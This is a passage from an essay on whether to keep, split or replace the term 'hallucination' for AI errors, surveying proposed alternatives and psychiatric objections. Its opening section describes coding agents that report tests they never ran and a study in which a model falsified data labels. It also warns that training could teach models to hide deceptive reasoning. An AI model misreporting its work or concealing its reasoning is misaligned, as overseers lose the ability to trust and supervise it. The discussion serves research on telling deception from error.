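A developer who mistakes deception for an innocent error is likely to choose the wrong remedy. If a coding agent reports a test result after noting in its reasoning that no test ran, a clearer log or a better search tool would not make its reports true. The developer would also miss a warning that the agent may be deceptive on other tasks. OpenAI gives deception special attention partly because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise.

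Mistaking an error for deception also causes problems. Honesty training won't help an agent that misreads its log to read it correctly, though the agent may learn to add a disclaimer to every report. The developer may spend months looking for a motive that doesn't exist. If training also penalizes reasoning that merely looks deceptive, the model may learn to leave such reasoning out, which would make real deception harder to find.

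Experiments can separate the two causes by changing the information and the incentive one at a time. If a clearer log reduces false reports, the agent was probably misreading the original. If false reports decline when the prompt says that reporting failure is acceptable, the agent could probably have reported accurately all along. If both changes help, both causes are present.

Apollo's study included a comparison of this kind. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. At its earlier rate, it would have falsified about 34. The model could evidently label the data correctly, so inability is a poor explanation for the false labels. The warning might have made it more careful rather than more honest. Giving it a neutral instruction to be careful would test that.

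### What a sound claim would report

Developers could make claims about narrower failures without giving up the chapter heading. The contents page of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, already lists factual hallucinations, false premises, MASK and hallucinated inputs separately under "Honesty and hallucinations". A claim that survives the split would include:

- **The failure and its definition**, with a separate rate for each type.
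- **What the rate is a share of**, and how often the model was right or abstained.
- **The conditions**, including the tools, the instructions, and whether the questions came from an earlier model's mistakes.
- **Evidence about the cause**, such as the model's answer to a neutral question or the effect of changing the incentive.
- **What got worse**, including sycophancy and dishonesty under pressure.
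- **How far the result extends**, with the types of task and levels of risk that the developer did not test.

For example, a developer might write: "In 1,000 coding tasks with a complete log, the new model never reported a test it had not run. The previous model did so in 40. We did not test tasks longer than an hour."

Even that claim leaves room for failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably likely:

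$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent. A company whose agents file 10,000 reports a day on similar tasks could still receive 30 false ones.

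## Whether to keep, split or replace the word

A developer who reports each failure separately still has to decide whether to call them all hallucinations. Critics of the word have proposed two remedies that are easy to confuse. One is to give the same errors a better name, which may change what people assume about them but still groups them together. The other is to stop grouping them and name each type separately.

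### What each name implies

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit" in 2024. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast a chatbot with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyesight normally represents the world, and in this case it has failed. They argue that a chatbot only produces humanlike text, so nothing has failed when the text is false. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) had already objected that medical terms wrongly imply a malfunction.

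On this view, a chatbot is "bullshitting even when it says true things". "Bullshit" therefore applies to everything a model writes, so it can't replace a word for only the false statements. The proposal also relies on the argument that true and false answers come from the same process. GPT-5-mini's behavior counts against that argument, since the model mostly declined to answer the questions it would have got wrong.

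Fisher (2024) doubts that a system without a mind can be indifferent to anything, or even say anything. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore suggests a definition that doesn't require a mind: a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Whether a model does this depends on how developers build it. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. Two replies are too few to show that the system had begun to check its answers, because replies also vary by chance. It is also unclear what would count as checking, since a model that declines because it doesn't recognize a name has assessed its own knowledge rather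 than the truth of an answer.

"Confabulation" implies that the model fills a gap without intending to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer it to "hallucination" because it doesn't imply perception or consciousness. Confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, so they also compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and human oversight to the missing right hemisphere. They offer no evidence that models work this way, and the case for human oversight doesn't depend on the comparison.

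In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) describe why they gave up their proposal to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". The physician Teva Brender had replied to them that "confabulation" also makes a program sound alive. According to AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, Brender argued that the word's definition mentions an absence of intent to deceive, and that intention implies goals. Hatem and colleagues now recommend "AI misinformation".

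de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, divide the errors as well as renaming them. They use "confabulation" for language models and keep "hallucination" for speech recognition programs, which sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording is silent or unclear. They call a model that repeats an error from its training data simply misinformed. Their boundaries are still uncertain. They count the mistake about Moses and the ark as a confabulation, for example, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion if the model knows that the ark was Noah's.

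"Fabrication" describes the output without assuming how it arose. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) uses it to mean creating sources, data, documents or testimonies that don't exist, without implying intent. Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, paired it with "falsification" after asking ChatGPT for studies of how antipsychotic drugs affect the thalamus. ChatGPT supplied five references, three of which Emsley could not find, and it also misreported papers that did exist. The two words come from a US government definition of research misconduct, in which fabrication means making up data and falsification means altering or omitting it. This origin makes them sound like accusations, and Emsley accepts "confabulation" as the better word if we assume no malicious intent.

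The names fit different members of the list of eight failures:

| Name | What it implies about the cause | Fits well | Fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullshit | The model doesn't assess whether the answer is true | The imaginary bookstore | A false report by an agent whose reasoning notes that no test ran |
| Confabulation | The model fills a gap in its knowledge | The imaginary bookstore, and some invented citations | The misconception, and the summary with the wrong date |
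| Fabrication | Nothing | The invented citation and the imaginary bookstore | The outdated Olympics answer |
| Factual error | Nothing | All eight, if a false report counts | A true detail that a summary's source doesn't support |

### Whether a mental metaphor helps

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that people use metaphors to understand a less familiar subject through a more familiar one. Someone who feels "a little rusty", for instance, is drawing on what everyone knows about machines. Pantsar and Fabry say a metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different, because there is no workable way to match their features, or because the supposedly familiar subject is itself unclear.

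Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in three ways. Hallucinating requires conscious experience, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucination is also a fault in perception, whereas writing an answer is an action. Finally, researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are. "Confabulation" is similarly unclear. Limiting it to false memories of one's own past would make it clearer, but a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. "Bullshit" fails because a chatbot has no agenda. Hicks and colleagues suggested that we can treat a chatbot as if it intended to mislead people about what it is doing, but Pantsar and Fabry reply that describing a system as if it had intentions doesn't give it any.

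The complaint about unclear sources is the easiest to answer. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* also reports that human hallucinations vary considerably in their nature and mechanisms, yet psychiatrists still find the word useful. The other two complaints assume that people still read "hallucination" as a metaphor. It may have become a technical term, like "memory" and "virus", which engineers use without inferring that computers recall experiences or fall ill. Šekrst (2024), in *Chinese Chat Room*, warns that the word presupposes perception but accepts that parallels between people and AI systems can justify borrowed terms such as "knowledge".

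Pantsar and Fabry reply that many readers may not recognize the metaphor. People know that a thermostat doesn't want anything, but they are less sure about a chatbot that apologizes. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving different groups the same warning with "hallucinates", "confabulates" or "makes factual errors", then comparing what each group believes about the system and how often its members check an answer.

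A related complaint is that the word protects developers. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* argues that it makes a predictable fault sound like a charming human quirk and shifts the blame to the machine. "Bullshit" may have the same problem, since it also describes the program as though it were a person. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, calls for memorable names for particular problems rather than one moral judgment on all of them.

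Pantsar and Fabry recommend plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong". These avoid the metaphor, but they cover a different set of outputs. They would exclude the 2016 election date that Maynez and colleagues counted as a hallucination, because the date was correct. They would also include every arithmetic slip, which makes the new category even more mixed than the old one.

### The objection from psychiatry

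In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and the humanities researcher Kristoffer Nielbo objected to the word "hallucination" in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They argued that it is imprecise, because a model has no senses to misperceive with, and that it stigmatizes people who do hallucinate by using their symptom as a name for a machine's faults. According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they suggested more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization", which they hoped would help researchers understand how errors arise.

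Their labels also imply a theory, since both name kinds of bad reasoning. "Hasty generalization" might suit a model that applies a common pattern to an exception. Neither label suits a guessed birthday, which doesn't follow from any pattern.

The stigma objection doesn't depend on whether hallucination is a natural kind, so evidence about mechanisms can't answer it. It also applies to "confabulation", a symptom of dementia and of Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, which advises technology companies on terms to avoid, recommends replacing "hallucinate" when possible. Neither the list nor Hatem and colleagues' editorial measures the harm. Psychiatrists have changed names over stigma before. In 2002, Japan replaced its term for schizophrenia, which meant "mind-split disease". Unlike that term, which was applied directly to patients,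 "AI hallucination" could stigmatize them only by association.

The harm may therefore be small, but it is also easy to avoid when a plain phrase works just as well. The Initiative's replacements don't all work as well. "Factual error" is clear, but "false positive" already means a test result that wrongly reports something as present.

### The argument for dropping the category

Some philosophers argue that scientists should drop a term if the things it covers have too little in common. In 1997 Paul Griffiths made this case about "emotion". The word covers quick, automatic reactions, such as fear at a sudden noise, and slower states such as guilt, which depend on complex thought. Griffiths compared it to "superlunary", an old word for everything beyond the Moon. Stars and planets are beyond the Moon, but there is no science of superlunary things as such. In 2009 Edouard Machery argued similarly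 about "concept". He doubted that people store and retrieve all concepts by the same rules. A person's concept of a dog may be a list of typical features, a set of memories of particular dogs or a theory of why dogs behave as they do.

The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A category is useful to a science if what researchers learn about some members applies to others.
2. The members of this category share too little for that, although smaller groups within it share more.
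3. Keeping the term does harm, because researchers extend findings too far or look for one theory where they need several.
4. They have, or could easily devise, better terms for the smaller groups.
5. Researchers should therefore stop using the broad term in their theories.

For hallucination, the second premise has considerable support. Detectors trained on one collection of answers can do no better than chance on another, and methods that correct errors made despite knowledge do much less for errors from ignorance. But probes transfer between sets of general factual questions, so the premise is better supported for hallucination as a whole than for false answers about obscure facts.

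The third premise is also plausible. Ackermann and Emanuilov, for example, might have defended their narrower claim about sparse training data more successfully if they had not tried to explain every hallucination.

The fourth premise is the weakest because the proposed subtypes, like the broad term, lack settled definitions. "Extrinsic" has had at least three meanings, and "confabulation" has two in papers that share an author. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats "fabrication" as another name for confabulation, so an invented source that a model gives consistently would not count as fabrication.

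### Three replies

In everyday and legal use, "hallucination" only needs to mean a false statement presented as true. In 2023 a lawyer got into trouble for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. A judge in such a case needs to know that the cited cases don't exist and that the lawyer didn't check them, but not which features were active inside the model. Griffiths and Machery could accept this, because their argument is about scientific theories and gives no reason to correct a lawyer who says "hallucination" or a parent who says "emotion".

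Medicine also has umbrella terms that remain useful while researchers look for causes. When a patient reports a fever, a doctor knows to measure their temperature and look for an infection. But fever is a more unified category than hallucination seems to be. Many infections cause fever through the same final step, in which the brain raises the body's target temperature, so one drug can lower most fevers. Pain is a closer comparison because it can come from damaged tissue or damaged nerves, and many drugs that relieve the first kind do little for the second. Doctors still ask patients about pain in general, then work out which type it is before choosing a treatment.

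Splitting too early can also entrench bad subtypes. The DSM long divided schizophrenia into subtypes such as paranoid and catatonic. The fifth edition dropped them in 2013 because clinicians applied them unreliably, patients moved between them, and they predicted treatment response poorly. By then, researchers had spent decades selecting patients by subtype.

The scheme in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) could cause a similar problem. It keeps "hallucination" as the general term and lists factual, context-conflicting, input-conflicting and citation hallucinations under it. The first three types are defined by what the output conflicts with and the last by what the output is about, so an invented reference is both a factual and a citation hallucination. Hospitals that recorded errors this way might count the same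 error differently.

This reply is a reason to treat subtypes as provisional, but not to avoid them. Researchers can also describe a group by its test result, such as "wrong in all ten wordings", without naming it. That description stays accurate even if the theory behind it turns out to be wrong.

### Choosing by purpose

| Purpose | Keep "hallucination" | Split it | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
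| Warning users | Familiar, but may suggest a rare glitch | Can tell people what to check | A phrase such as "may give false answers" needs no explanation |
| Building detectors | Too broad to be a target | Lets engineers match the method to the error | Makes no difference unless the new term is narrower |
| Explaining causes | Works as the name of a topic | Necessary, if the types stay open to revision | May add an untested theory |
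| Regulating | Needs a legal definition anyway | Types based on causes are hard to verify from outside | "False" and "unsupported" describe things a court can check |

A general warning is enough to make people cautious, but a specific one can tell them what to do. In a study that Emsley cites, ChatGPT produced 115 medical references, of which 47 per cent were fabricated, 46 per cent real but inaccurate, and only 7 per cent real and accurate. A reader who checked only that each reference existed would have caught about half of the bad ones. Leading models now invent far fewer references, but the advice to check both that a source exists and that it supports the claim still applies. Researchers who study how the public responds to false information need such distinctions less. *New sources of inaccuracy* keeps "AI hallucinations" as a general term and considers how an authoritative tone may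 lead people to trust them, which could happen whatever caused the error.

Engineers building detectors would benefit most from splitting the word. They can look for variation between repeated answers to catch guesses, compare a summary with its document, and compare an agent's report with its log. None of these methods can replace the other two, and renaming the failures "confabulation" or "bullshit" wouldn't change that. Specialist fields may need their own definitions. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) reports growing interest in more rigorous and specific definitions.

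Errors that look alike can have different causes, so researchers who want to explain them need narrower terms than "hallucination". The broad term can still serve as the title of a conference session or as a search term for finding one another's work. Replacing it with a word that implies a cause is riskier. If everyone called these errors confabulations, a researcher might assume that the model lacked the fact and never test whether it had the fact but failed to recall it.

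Regulators usually care about consequences. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (2025) notes that health care tends to define hallucination by its potential for harm, and counts misleading statements and errors of reasoning as well as false facts. A rule based on harm can apply to a wrong dose whether the model guessed it or misread the patient's notes. European data protection law likewise requires personal data to be accurate, regardless of the kind of error. But causes matter when a regulator has to decide what a company should have done. If a coding agent falsely reports that its tests passed, the company's records would have to show which possible causes it had investigated.
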